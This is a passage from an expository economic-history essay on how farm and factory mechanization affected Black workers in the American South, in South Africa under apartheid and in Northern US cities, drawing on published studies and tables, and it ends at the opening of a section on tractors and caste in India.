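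After subtracting the effect of higher yields, the causes in the table account for only 13 to 45 percent of the decline. Part of the rest came from the Soil Bank, a federal program that paid growers in 1956–58 and 1964 to plant grass instead of cotton. In 1958 farmers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton for these payments. Grove and Heinicke estimate that the program reduced hand picking by at least 14 percent in a Soil Bank year, more than the average annual decline from all causes. As in the 1930s, field workers lost work because the government paid landowners to idle their land.

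Northern jobs still drew workers away from Southern farms. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang 2024) compares Southern counties whose earlier migrants had settled in different parts of the North. Counties whose migrants had settled in places that attracted more newcomers between 1940 and 1970 lost more farm workers and adopted more tractors. This is strong evidence that departures encouraged mechanization, as they had after the flood, but a comparison between counties cannot measure what share of all departures was due to Northern jobs.

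The balance between push and pull probably changed over time. Wright describes the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as one of push, which fits the wartime rise in picking pay and its later fall. Even in the 1950s, the mechanical picker was only one reason people moved. Heinicke, in separate work, attributes at most a quarter of that decade's migration to the machine alone. The machine could still have had a large effect on picking jobs, because some displaced pickers stayed where they were or moved to nearby towns. Many migrants were also leaving segregation or poor schools.

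Most people who went north during the two world wars chose to go, but the tenants whom landlords evicted in the 1930s had no choice, and neither did many of the cotton pickers who lost their work to machines in the 1950s. Those pickers were also less able to start again elsewhere, since people with more schooling and better prospects were more likely to have left already. The federal government paid for much of the research that adapted cotton plants, gins and chemicals to the mechanical picker, but Congress did not enact proposals to retrain or relocate the displaced farm workers.

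## What became of farm workers no longer needed: the American South and South Africa, 1950–1985

For decades Southern planters had used fines, debts and sheriffs to keep Black workers on the land. Once machines began picking cotton, many planters wanted the same people to leave. The historian Greta de Jong estimates in History News Network's *When the Robots Take Our Jobs* that mechanization displaced 3.7 million farm workers across the South between 1940 and 1970. In South Africa, tractors and combine harvesters also reduced the need for Black workers and tenants, and more than a million of them lost their homes on white-owned farms between 1960 and 1982. But Black Southerners were winning the vote and could move to any city in the country, while Black South Africans had neither right.

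### What planters gave besides pay

Before mechanization, planters gave workers more than a share of the crop. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, treat this paternalism as an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged faithful service for benefits they could not buy. Collins, reviewing their later book *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, mentions medical and legal help, recreation and credit among these benefits. The most important benefit, according to Alston and Ferrie (1999), was protection from violence. Black workers lacked civil rights, so it mattered a great deal to have a landlord who would speak to the sheriff for them.

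Landlords could not watch dozens of families on scattered plots, but a family that feared losing its landlord's protection had reason to work carefully without supervision. It also had reason to stay, which saved the landlord the cost of finding and training a replacement.

Suppose a family would work for $300 a year for an employer who offered only cash. A planter who also protected the family and paid its doctor's bills could hire it for $200 if the family valued that help at $100. If the help cost the planter $40, the family's labor would cost him $240 instead of $300. If the federal government then gave every family the same protection and medical care, the planter's help would be worth nothing to the family, and he would have to pay the full $300 in cash. A planter could therefore lose from a welfare program even if Northern taxpayers paid for all of it.

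### Southern power in Congress

Planters had the power to stop such programs. The South elected Democrats almost exclusively, its members of Congress often held their seats for decades, and both houses gave committee chairs to the members who had served longest. This let Southern members block most national welfare bills.

When Congress created old-age and unemployment insurance in 1935, it left out farm workers. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie 1985) argues that Southern resistance to these programs came from a desire to keep farm labor cheap and dependent on landlords. The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency set up in 1937, lent money to poor tenants, organized cooperatives and pressed landlords for better leases. By 1943 planters and their allies in Congress had drastically cut the programs that most threatened landlords.

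Alston and Ferrie also point to congressional votes on the Bracero Program, which brought Mexican farm workers to the United States from 1942 to 1964. Arkansas and Texas were the only Southern states that received many of these workers, yet Southern members of Congress supported the program more than members from any other region did. Alston and Ferrie argue that growers in California or Michigan who could hire Mexicans had less reason to recruit Southern sharecroppers.

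After machines took over the harvest, planters gained little from workers' loyalty, and Southern members of Congress let welfare programs grow "in ways consistent with their interests," according to Alston and Ferrie. In 1964, Southern-dominated committees approved both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, the main law of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Ten Southern senators supported the Economic Opportunity Act, according to Ballantyne's *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s* (2023).

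The historian J. Morgan Kousser, who reviewed Alston and Ferrie's book for the Independent Institute, agreed that Southern members had no general objection to federal spending, since they welcomed farm loans, price supports and flood control. Racism alone could not explain the exclusion of farm workers, because the exclusion hurt more white workers than Black ones. But Kousser thought that a wish for low wages explained the votes about as well as paternalism did. California's large growers, who relied on migrants and offered them no protection, fought government interference in farm labor just as hard as Southern planters did. Nobody knows how many landlords provided old-age or medical care, or how generous it was. Farm Security officials told Myrdal, for *An American Dilemma*, that planters' paternalism and tenants' dependence on it were among the toughest problems they faced. That suggests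 the practice was familiar, but not that workers gained much from it.

Which explanation is right matters little for workers' bargaining power, because either motive would lead planters to oppose anything that made it easier for workers to refuse them. The timing is a bigger problem for Alston and Ferrie. Congress extended Social Security to farm workers in steps in 1950, 1954 and 1956, when people still picked most cotton by hand. Planters who wanted to protect paternalism would have had reason to fight these changes, unless they already expected machines to replace their workers. Kousser wanted letters or statements from members of Congress that would settle what they were thinking.

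A Senate vote in 1969, when machines already picked most of the cotton, gives another reason to doubt that mechanization was the main cause. Eight of 24 Southern senators, counting Kentucky's two, voted for a much more generous food stamp program. Ballantyne finds that senators from states with smaller Black populations were more likely to push for food aid. The only one of the eight from the Deep South was Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who had quietly sought Black votes in 1968 and began publicly touring poor districts after winning. The pattern fits an explanation based on voters better than one based on planters' need for labor.

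Even these senators opposed a guaranteed income and supported requiring aid recipients to work, usually for low wages. Employers of low-paid workers still had influence after the plantations stopped needing those workers.

### Evictions and food in the Mississippi Delta

De Jong's study of the plantation counties found that planters used relief to put pressure on Black residents. Planters had mainly worried about how to get Black people to work for them, but by the 1960s they worried more about what to do with people whose work they no longer needed and who might soon outvote them. In counties with Black majorities, landowners feared that new officials would tax them to pay for schools and job training. *Who Lost the War on Poverty?* (de Jong 2016) describes how Southern leaders restricted welfare and did little about unemployment, hoping that jobless families would leave and no longer vote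 there. By the mid-1960s these policies had forced hundreds of thousands of Black Southerners out of the region, according to *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, a chapter of de Jong's book on the period.

Eviction was a simple way to punish people who tried to vote. In Fayette County, Tennessee, landlords evicted Black farmers who registered, and families spent months in muddy tents, where gunmen shot at them. The U.S. Justice Department had the evictions declared unlawful in 1962, according to the Zinn Education Project. In August 1962, Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked for 18 years on a plantation in Sunflower County, Mississippi, tried to register. The owner told her to withdraw her application or leave, and she left that night.

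Mechanization made such threats easier to carry out, because a planter with a mechanical picker did not have to replace an evicted family before the harvest, as planters had in 1910. Planters also owed day laborers no food or housing, as the Mississippi Secretary of State notes, so many families relied in winter on surplus food that the federal government supplied and county officials distributed.

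In neighboring Leflore County, the all-white board of supervisors held a meeting in November 1962, open only to white residents, to decide whether to continue this program. Organizers from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, or SNCC, had begun registering Black voters there that year. A bank president, J. H. Peebles, proposed ending the program, and those present voted 40 to 29 to do so. More than 20,000 sharecroppers and farm workers lost a reliable source of food, according to the Southern Foodways Alliance's *The Greenwood Food Blockade*. The SNCC organizer Sam Block estimated that fewer than one in a hundred of the people affected were white.

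Leflore County's cutoff of surplus food helped the movement it was meant to punish. The supervisors had taken food even from people who had never tried to vote. Since staying away from the courthouse hadn't protected their food aid, these people had less to lose by trying to register. SNCC gave out food and clothes through the winter, and its organizers suggested that the hundreds of people in line all walk to the courthouse and register first. SNCC Digital Gateway's *Leflore County cuts off surplus commodities* describes how this reached people who had never spoken to an organizer. By March 1963 every SNCC field organizer in Mississippi had come to the county.

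Sunflower County cut off food in a less obvious way, by switching from handing out surplus food to the new food stamp program in the spring of 1966. A county could not do both at once. Stamps were worth more than they cost, but a family had to buy them each month with cash, and one that earned nothing between December and April could not pay even the discounted price. More than 10,000 people lost their food aid in the switch.

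Senator James Eastland, who owned about 5,000 acres in the county, had supported the Food Stamp Act. He told Johnson that local merchants wanted stamps because free food reduced their sales. Eastland's support for the law fits Alston and Ferrie's claim that Southerners accepted programs that suited them, and the law's effect in Sunflower fits de Jong's account of hunger as policy. In 1967 the government paid his plantation about $168,500 to take cotton land out of production. The county's Black population fell by 7,758 between 1960 and 1970 and by another 1,670 in the next decade. Nobody knows how many of those who left would have stayed if they had been able to eat, because jobs in Northern cities were also drawing people away.

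The federal budget favored landowners in the Delta. Representative Jamie Whitten, whose district covered most of the region, chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the Agriculture Department's spending. In the 1960s, farmers who made up 0.3 percent of the district's people received $23.5 million in subsidies, while the 59 percent who lived in poverty received $4 million in food aid. On average, each subsidy recipient got more than a thousand times as much as each poor resident. Whitten also killed a program to teach displaced Black farm workers to drive tractors.

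Black families who owned land were harder to punish. Holmes County, on the edge of the Delta, had many Black-owned farms in its hills. *A Powerful Chronicle of Black Resilience in Holmes County, MS* (Miller 2026) recounts how the Farm Security Administration created and funded a cooperative of small Black farmers at Milestone, which survived into the 1960s. Planters had attacked the agency because it made tenants less dependent on them, as it did at Milestone. The county became one of the civil rights movement's strongholds.

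Federal money later gave some displaced workers a way to stay. The Tufts-Delta Health Center in Mississippi trained and hired former farm laborers as nurses, nutritionists and office managers, and local residents set up a vegetable farm that employed and fed hungry people. The Federation of Southern Cooperatives, founded by veterans of the civil rights movement, used federal grants to help others start businesses. Local officials fought these projects, which reached a small fraction of the displaced workers.

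### Why Jim Crow ended

Jim Crow was the system of segregation laws and voting barriers that Southern states built after Reconstruction. Its legal basis collapsed between 1954 and the late 1960s, as machines took over the cotton harvest. Holley argues that the mechanical picker helped make the civil rights movement possible by letting planters grow cotton without the old plantation workforce. This is plausible because landowners who no longer need captive workers have less to lose from those workers' freedom.

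Events in the Delta suggest that mechanization, if anything, strengthened planters' opposition to Black political power. Planters there had mechanized much of the harvest by the early 1960s, yet they resisted Black voting as fiercely as ever. They had less to lose if Black workers left, but Black election victories threatened them as much as before. *The Senator and the Sharecropper* (The New Press) describes how Senator James Eastland, a Delta planter, used his chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee to block civil rights bills. He kept opposing such bills after machines arrived, and the Senate had to bypass his committee to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

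Voter registration also changed too suddenly for the gradual spread of machines to explain it. Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, nearly 40 percent of Black adults across the South were registered to vote, but only about 7 percent were in Mississippi. Under the act, the federal government sent examiners to counties that had refused to register Black citizens, and within about two years around 60 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered.

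Congress would probably not have passed these laws without the protests of the early 1960s, many of them in cities such as Birmingham, where bus companies and department stores depended on Black customers. Migration also helped, because Black Southerners who moved north could vote at once, and both parties wanted their support in closely divided states. Mechanization contributed to that migration, so it indirectly helped to end Jim Crow. Its direct effect was greater on welfare policy than on segregation, though the Social Security votes of the 1950s suggest that other factors also shaped welfare policy.

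### Combines in the Western Transvaal

South African farmers mechanized their maize harvest about two decades after American planters began to mechanize cotton. In *Mechanizing Farming* (1984), de Klerk surveyed 61 farms in the Western Transvaal, the country's main maize region in most years. Combine harvesters reaped 25 to 30 percent of the land planted with maize in 1968 and about 95 percent by 1981. Silos and bulk trucks replaced the 90-kilogram sacks that teams of men had filled and loaded by hand, and farmers began spraying weeds instead of hiring people to hoe them. The table shows the number of seasonal workers per 1,000 hectares.

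| Task and workers' home | 1968 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, workers from outside the farms | about 100 | under 20 |
| Harvest, workers living on white-owned farms | 10 | 16 |
| Hoeing, workers from outside the farms | 22 | 6 |
| Hoeing, workers living on white-owned farms | 36 | 17 |

Most of the outsiders came from Bophuthatswana, one of the poor rural territories that the government called homelands and set aside for Black people. Seasonal employment in the six districts fell from about 105,000 people to between 40,000 and 45,000.

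Farmers said they had bought combines mainly because they could not find workers. De Klerk thought there was some truth in this, because mines and factories were hiring men in the early 1970s and farm pay had fallen behind. But by his calculation combines were cheaper than hand harvesting on any farm that produced more than 250 tonnes, which even in 1968 included about nine farms in ten. The labor shortage therefore only prompted a switch that would have saved most farmers money anyway. Most of the men who lost farm work probably found jobs in town, but most of the women probably did not, and de Klerk concluded that women in the Black rural areas suffered most.

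The machines also changed who could bargain with farmers. Farmers had needed strong men to reap by hand and lift sacks, and had to go to the homelands to negotiate for them. With machines, they could use the wives and children of their own permanent workers, who lived on the farm and could hardly refuse. Drivers and mechanics gained, because employers in towns also wanted their skills. Permanent workers' pay rose about two and a half times after inflation between 1970 and 1981, though the figures for the two years come from different surveys. But fewer members of each family had permanent jobs, so family income from farm work probably fell.

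### Removal to the homelands

The state played a larger part in most of South Africa than on these maize farms, where de Klerk found that relocation policy was at most a minor cause of mechanization. The state acted mainly through land law. Acts of 1913 and 1936 reserved about 13 percent of the country for Black people, who made up 70 percent of the population. Elsewhere most Black families could live on farmland only as registered workers or tenants. The government then closed off these exceptions (Haysom and Armstrong 1984, *Population Relocation and the Law*).

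A labor tenant worked for a landowner, usually for six months of the year and for little or no pay, in return for grazing and a plot to farm. From the 1960s the South African government banned this arrangement district by district, and in 1979 it banned it everywhere. Wage workers could stay only while they had their jobs, so those who became too old, too ill or unnecessary lost the right to their houses. Anyone who remained was a "squatter" whom officials could prosecute and evict. Official labor boards also made farmers dismiss workers they did not immediately need. Some Delta planters had let old workers stay out of a sense of obligation, but South African landowners who did so could be prosecuted.

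The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who documented the removals, estimated how many people the government and landowners moved between 1960 and 1982:

| Type of removal | People |
|---|---|
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| Under the Group Areas Act, which segregated towns by race | 834,000 |
| Other urban relocation | 730,000 |
| From Black-owned land outside the homelands, and to consolidate homeland borders | 614,000 |

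Evans warns that accurate totals are hard to establish, and cites the project's figure of about a million farm tenants evicted between 1960 and 1980, most of whom went to the homelands. The figures also combine evictions that had different causes. Haysom and Armstrong write that the state carried out most of the early farm removals, while farmers often carried out later ones, dismissing scattered families as they mechanized or bought out their neighbors. According to New Frame, evictions in Natal, where labor tenancy was common, peaked between the late 1960s and the 1970s with heavy state backing.

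Evicted families in South Africa could not move freely to a city as displaced sharecroppers did. Black South Africans had to carry a pass book. They had the right to live in a town only if they had been born there, had worked there without a break for 15 years, or had worked there for one employer for 10 years. Others needed a job or a permit to look for one. Police made 12 million arrests under these laws between 1948 and the early 1980s, according to Cultural Survival. The share of the African population living in the homelands rose from 39.5 percent in 1960 to 54 percent in 1980.

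The system also let employers pay a worker only enough to support one person. A man from a homeland could work in a mine or factory, but his family had to stay behind and grow what food it could.

### Did employers turn against apartheid?

Merle Lipton argued in *Capitalism and Apartheid* that economic growth gave employers reasons to oppose apartheid. Freund's *Defending South African Capitalism* (1987) summarizes and criticizes this argument. Farmers and mine owners had long benefited from controls that supplied them with many cheap, unskilled workers. Factory owners needed a settled and educated workforce, but the law kept Black workers out of many skilled jobs to protect white ones. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Capitalism against apartheid*, Lipton thought these rules were costly to business and restricted it. As manufacturing grew and machines replaced unskilled workers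 in mining and farming, more employers came to prefer a free labor market.

The maize farms offer some support for this, because a farmer with combines needed a few good drivers more than many reapers. But they also show why farmers were slow to change their minds. Many approved of a government training school for farm workers in principle but hesitated to send their own, because drivers tended to leave soon after they qualified. Pass laws kept skilled workers on the farm, which gave farmers who depended on them a new reason to support the laws.

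Freund accepts that employers and apartheid diverged but thinks Lipton exaggerates how far. In one survey, most metal foundry managers preferred migrants from the homelands, whom they considered more obedient. In a 1986 study, 45 percent of managers still wanted to keep some or all of the controls on movement. Lipton's own description of business and government after 1948 is a "surly working relationship". Two decades later, *Paternalistic and condescending liberalism* calls the argument between Lipton and Marxist historians a storm in a teacup.

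For farm workers, timing matters more than either side's general theory. Mechanization in the 1970s made their labor unnecessary before factory owners had enough reason or influence to challenge the pass laws, so machines first made removal easier. Reform also reached farms late. In February 1985 a minister announced that forced removals would stop, but Laurine Platzky, who coordinated a national campaign against them, said in June that two million people were still under threat. At least half were farm laborers whom owners could evict when they became too old or sick to work, according to Mail & Guardian's *Two million to face forced removal* (1985).

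### Movement, votes and a higher government

Landowners in the two countries had similar reasons to get rid of workers they no longer needed. The greatest immediate difference for the workers was whether they could move freely. A family that left Sunflower County could move to Chicago or Memphis, keep its citizenship, vote and look for factory work. In Natal, evicted families usually had to go to an overcrowded homeland with little land or work. When the government declared four homelands independent, it stripped about eight million people of their South African citizenship.

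In the American South, state and local officials were also subject to the federal government. County supervisors and state legislators in Mississippi were as determined to control Black residents as officials in Pretoria were, but they could not stop the Justice Department from suing, federal examiners from registering voters, or federal agencies from funding a clinic. The federal government was an unreliable ally, as Whitten's budgets show, and acted mainly when protest and Northern votes made inaction politically risky. In South Africa, the national government itself designed the removals, and almost none of the people it removed could vote against it.

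All South African adults could vote from 1994, but evictions from farms continued. *Evictions from farms* (Wegerif, 2005) reports on a survey of more than 8,000 households that measured evictions before and after the change. Landowners evicted 737,114 people from farms between 1984 and 1993 and 942,303 between 1993 and 2004, according to the World Socialist Web Site. The second period was longer, so the yearly rate rose only slightly. One labor tenant told Human Rights Watch that a new owner had ordered him to stop plowing his field, sell his cattle and work for 30 rand a month. The owner evicted him six times, and he came back each time.

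Women and children made up 77 percent of the people evicted. Landowners treated women's and children's right to a home as part of a man's job, even when the women and children worked on the farm themselves.

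## Factory automation and Black workers in American cities, 1950–2020

Many of the families who left the cotton fields moved to Detroit, Chicago and other industrial cities, where factories paid good wages to people with little schooling. Black men entered these factories late and mostly in the lowest jobs. By the early 1960s the auto plants were already cutting their workforces, and several writers predicted that machines would soon leave Black Americans with no place in the economy.

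### Predictions of uselessness

James Boggs grew up in Alabama, left for the North at seventeen, and went to work in Detroit's auto plants during the Second World War. In 1963 he described how Chrysler had moved the work of 1,800 machine-shop employees to a new plant that needed 596. He argued that farmers who lost their livelihoods to machines in the 1920s could take assembly-line jobs, but that workers displaced by automation had nowhere to go. He thought society would have to feed them, and he expected taxpayers who still had jobs to resent it.

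In *The Negro and Cybernation*, Boggs (1966) argued that new machines, from the cotton gin onward, had created more work than they saved. White workers moved up into the better jobs, and Black workers took over the jobs, houses and schools they left behind. Boggs called this the role of a scavenger. Cybernation, or automation run by computers, was now eliminating the bad jobs on which that role depended, so Black Americans would still be at the bottom, "but on the outside rather than on the inside." He found some hope in this, because people outside the factories could use their votes to demand a share of what the machines produced.

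Boggs belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of activists and academics that sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March 1964. The committee predicted almost unlimited output with less and less human labor. It described Black workers as "the hardest-hit," with unemployment at about 30 percent among Black teenagers, compared with 15 percent among all teenagers. It called promises of jobs a cruel hoax and proposed that the government guarantee every family an adequate income.

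The same year, the sociologists Sidney Willhelm and Elwin Powell warned that white workers would follow. In a passage quoted by the journalist Nat Hentoff (1965), they called the Black worker "merely a weathervane for the future." Willhelm's book *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970) argued that automation was moving Black Americans from exploitation to uselessness. White Americans had treated Black Americans brutally but had always wanted their labor. Willhelm feared that once the country no longer needed that labor, it might treat them as it had treated Native Americans, whose land it had wanted more than their work.

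The committee was wrong that the economy of the 1960s was running out of jobs. An essay in The New York Review of Books replied that unemployment was a serious problem, "but not because of automation," and noted that the rate had just dipped below 5 percent for the first time since 1957. As the economy boomed, the rate fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. Black unemployment fell too, to a little over 6 percent, but it was still about twice the white rate.

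### Who put Black workers in the replaceable jobs

Some labor historians call the idea that machines made Black workers obsolete a myth that excused employers' choices. The idea dates back to at least 1860, when Thomas Ewbank, a former head of the U.S. patent office, predicted that steam engines would end slavery by taking over the unthinking physical work for which he believed Black people were suited. Later employers kept Black workers away from machinery and then claimed that they could not handle it. Between 1918 and 1928, more than two-thirds of the Black workers at Ford's River Rouge complex were in the foundry, and managers said Black workers did not mind the heat. Around 1960, barely 1 percent of the apprentices in the auto union's skilled trades programs were Black.

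Employers also used the word "automation" for changes that had little to do with replacing people. Meatpacking companies moved plants from cities with strong unions to the rural South and gave workers power tools, but people still cut up the animals, only faster. When employers presented such decisions as technical progress, job losses seemed to be the fault of workers who lacked the right skills. So the federal government offered training. About 600,000 people completed courses under a 1962 law, but a 1968 report found no evidence that the program had lowered unemployment.

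This argument explains better than Willhelm's why Black workers were the first to lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that the machines were harmless. Chrysler's new plant did have 1,200 fewer jobs, and Boggs himself complained of layoffs and faster work for those who remained. Employers had put Black workers in the jobs that were easiest to cut, and machines then helped eliminate those jobs.

### Lost factory jobs

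From 1940 to the mid-1970s the pay of Black men rose toward that of white men. How much of this progress lasted depends on whether one counts men without jobs. In *Divergent Paths* (2018), the economists Patrick Bayer and Kerwin Charles counted all men, including those without jobs, and found that the earnings gap between the median Black man and the median white man had grown back to its 1950 size. Yet Black men had nearly caught up in schooling, with the gap in the share who had dropped out of high school falling from 28 percentage points in 1960 to 5 in 2010.

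In *Torn Apart?*, Gould tests whether the decline of factory work explains this lack of progress. Between 1960 and 2010, the share of men aged 25 to 55 who worked in manufacturing fell from 28 to 14 percent, and among Black men from 21 to 10 percent. Gould tracked American cities over these decades to see whether life got worse where the factory share fell more. A city might lose factories because it was already declining, so Gould also predicted each city's losses from its original mix of industries and how those industries fared in the rest of the country. Both methods gave similar results. The table shows the estimated effect of a 15-percentage-point fall in the factory share.

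| Outcome | Effect on Black Americans | Widening of the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men's wages | −14.7% | 13% |
| Men's employment rate | −5.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Women's marriage rate | −5.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Women's poverty rate | +10.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Children's poverty rate | +11.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Children living with one parent | +5.1 points | 4.4 points |

White families also lost, but much less. The table probably overstates the national effect on Black men, because their own factory share fell by 11 points rather than 15. Scaled down to 11 points, the loss is about 11 percent of wages and 4 points of employment. The employment loss would still be about half of the fall in Black men's employment rate, from 81 to 73 percent over the period.

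Black workers lost more than white workers partly because they had benefited more from factory jobs. In 1970 Black men in manufacturing earned 15.7 percent more than Black men of the same age and schooling in retail, while the premium for white men was 9.9 percent. Many Black workers also belonged to unions at factories. In 1983 unions represented 31.7 percent of Black workers, who have since lost union jobs faster than white workers, according to Equitable Growth's *African American workers are hurt more*.

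Most Black men never worked in a factory, so effects this large must have reached other jobs. One likely reason is that workers elsewhere lost the option of leaving for a factory job. A warehouse worker in a city full of car plants could ask for a raise and leave if the boss refused, but after the plants closed, the boss could refuse and hire a laid-off autoworker if the worker quit. Black women's wages fell too, although their employment did not. Many Black women without degrees found stable office work, and *From Plantations to Platforms* (Akanegbu 2026) points out that these clerical jobs are now highly exposed to AI.

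Gould's estimates cover factory job losses from any cause, including imports, so they don't isolate the effect of machines. *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s*, by Batistich and Bond, compares local areas by how exposed their industries were to Japanese competition. Imports lowered Black factory employment but raised white factory employment, because the surviving plants wanted more educated workers. The losses fell mainly on Black high school dropouts, and the gains went to white college graduates. The difference between the most and least exposed areas equaled 36 to 46 percent of the relative rise in the share of Black people outside the labor force. Black workers could therefore lose factory jobs even where the total number of those jobs held steady.

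### Why the pay gap stopped closing around 1980

Discrimination appears to have declined while the pay gap stood still. More than 60 percent of white Americans in a national survey opposed interracial marriage in 1980, and only about 10 percent did in 2010, as Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu (2021), in *Task Based Discrimination*, noted. The racial gap in scores on a standard skills test also narrowed. But among men with the same education, the pay gap had halved from about 40 log points in 1960 to 20 in 1980, and it was still about 20 in 2018. (A gap of 40 log points means that Black men earned about a third less than white men, and 20 means about 18 percent less.)

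*Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024), the published version of this work, explains the stall by treating every job as a bundle of tasks. Abstract tasks involve analysis and problem-solving, routine tasks follow fixed steps, manual tasks use the body, and contact tasks involve dealing with customers and coworkers. Each task adds to a man's log wage the price of the task, times how much of it his job requires, times his skill at it. The rest of his log wage doesn't depend on his skill.

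Two kinds of barrier hold Black men back. The first lowers what they earn for a task, partly because of a gap in skills, which Hurst and colleagues attribute to past discrimination and unequal schooling, and partly because employers pay Black men less for the same skill. The second keeps Black men out of a job, without lowering pay within it, because employers won't hire them or coworkers and customers treat them badly.

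Suppose abstract work is the only task. The average white man has a skill of 1 at it and holds a job that requires 1 unit of it. Barriers put the average Black man in a job that requires 0.8 units and reduce his effective skill to 0.8.

| Situation | Price of abstract work | White log wage | Black log wage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Price rises, barriers unchanged | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.45 | 0.25 |
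| Price rises, barriers fall | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.87 = 0.52 | 0.18 |

Employers are no more prejudiced in the second row than in the first, yet the gap is 7 log points wider. In the third row, the barriers are considerably lower, but the gap has only returned to its first-row size.

Hurst and colleagues find a similar pattern in the United States between 1980 and 2018. Falling racial barriers alone would have narrowed the racial wage gap by about 5.5 log points, but changes in task prices, mainly the rising price of abstract work, widened it by about 7. Before 1980, task prices had moved together, so the gains of 1960–80 came entirely from weaker racial barriers. Civil rights laws and wider minimum wage coverage are the most likely reasons.

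The jobs Black men entered fit this account. In 1960 only 2 percent of employed Black men with a bachelor's degree worked in sales, compared with 12 percent of white graduates. By 2018 about 10 percent of each group did. Sales is mostly contact work, and the barrier there came almost entirely from exclusion, so it fell as prejudice weakened. Engineering is abstract work, and white graduates are still twice as likely as Black graduates to be engineers. Hurst and colleagues attribute about half of the barrier in abstract work to the skill gap. Outside the South, discrimination was already small by 1990, so further declines could do little to offset the rising price of abstract work, and the pay gap widened. In the South, barriers kept falling and the gap kept narrowing.

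The model estimates barriers largely from which jobs Black men hold, so anything else that keeps them out of engineering, such as a lack of family savings for a long education, would also count as a barrier. The evidence on contact work is firmer because Black men were most underrepresented in such jobs in the states where white residents expressed the most prejudice in surveys, while the gap in abstract work showed no such pattern. Economists commonly link the rising price of abstract work to computers, which do routine work and make analysts more productive, but the model takes task prices as given and does not separate the effect of computers from that of trade or other causes.

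### Northern cities after the Great Migration

Cities also changed in response to the migrants. In *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022), the economist Ellora Derenoncourt compares Northern cities that received more Black Southerners between 1940 and 1970 with those that received fewer. Migrants may have chosen cities with good prospects, so Derenoncourt predicted each city's arrivals from where earlier migrants had settled and which Southern counties people were leaving. Black children who grew up in cities that received more migrants earned less as adults. The changes in these cities account for 27 percent of the current gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the North. The lower earnings seem to result from the places rather than the kinds of families that moved there, and Derenoncourt considers lasting segregation, more crime and heavier policing the most plausible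 reasons.

Some of the apparent damage from automation may have come from how Northern cities treated Black migrants. Automation and this treatment also made each other worse, since segregation kept many Black families in the neighborhoods that lost the most factories, far from new jobs in the suburbs.

### Prisons and unwanted labor

The number of Americans in prison or jail rose from 161 per 100,000 people in 1972 to 767 in 2007. In *Deadly Symbiosis* (2001), the sociologist Loïc Wacquant connects this rise to the decline of factory work. He describes slavery, Jim Crow and the Northern ghetto as successive institutions that both drew labor from Black Americans and kept them apart from white society. He argues that when factories no longer needed the ghetto's workers, its only remaining purpose was separation, and prisons took over that role.

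In the model of coercion, an employer has less reason to use force as a worker's labor loses value. Wacquant's claim is compatible with this because the state applies the force, at taxpayers' expense, and doesn't need the prisoner's work to be valuable.

As Wacquant's theory would predict, Black men with little schooling were especially likely to go to prison. The sociologists Becky Pettit and Bruce Western estimated in 2004 that 20 percent of Black men born between 1965 and 1969 had been to prison by their early thirties, compared with 3 percent of white men. Among Black men who had not finished high school, the figure was nearly 60 percent. Most surveys of wages and jobs leave prisoners out, so they understate the damage to employment.

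Studies by the sociologist Christopher Muller suggest that the link between imprisonment and the demand for labor is less simple. In *Exclusion and Exploitation* (2021), Muller argues that people in power have imprisoned Black Americans both to use their labor and to exclude them. Slaveholders rarely wanted to lose an enslaved worker's labor to prison. After emancipation, Southern states made imprisonment a source of labor by renting convicts to mines and railroads. When the boll weevil, an insect, ruined Georgia's cotton in the 1910s and 1920s, prison admissions of Black people for property crimes rose sharply, according to Muller and Daniel Schrage. That fits Wacquant's idea, although hungry families may also have stolen more.

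In the North, however, Muller found that the racial gap in imprisonment had already widened between 1880 and 1950 as Black migrants arrived, including in years when factories were eager to hire them. The later timing also fits Wacquant's argument poorly, because the prison population was still growing in 2000, when Black unemployment fell below 8 percent, then the lowest on record.

Rising crime is the most obvious rival explanation for the growth in imprisonment. The national murder rate doubled between 1963 and 1974, and Black neighborhoods suffered most. But the number of prisoners kept rising in the 1990s, when the murder rate fell by about 40 percent. A National Research Council review, *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014), attributed the growth in state imprisonment between 1980 and 2010 almost entirely to policy. More prison sentences per arrest and longer time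 served contributed about equally. Rising crime probably helped politicians pass harsher laws, and white resentment of the civil rights movement helped too. Some Black officials also supported those laws because their constituents were the main victims of crime, as the legal scholar James Forman Jr. showed for Washington, D.C., in *Locking Up Our Own* (2017).

Politics therefore explains the size of the prison boom better than the demand for labor does, but the loss of factory work helps explain who was most at risk of imprisonment. Men without steady jobs were more likely to commit some crimes, to sell drugs on the street where police could see them, and to lack money for a lawyer. Wacquant's account is weakest where it suggests that prisons grew in order to hold surplus workers, since lawmakers had other reasons for the laws they passed.

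Muller and Alexander Roehrkasse found that the racial gap in prison admissions narrowed in the early twenty-first century, while the gap between people with and without a college education grew rapidly among both Black and white Americans.

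## Tractors and caste in Indian villages since the 1960s

Many Black Southerners left the cotton fields for factories, where machines later displaced them, but most Dalits were still farm laborers when tractors began to spread across northern India in the 1960s. The constitution of 1950 had abolished untouchability, but higher castes still controlled most village land, work and credit. Few villagers worked in factories, which Marx had expected to dissolve hereditary occupations. For most Dalits, farm machines were the first machines to change how much their labor was worth to higher castes.

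### The halwaha and his bullocks

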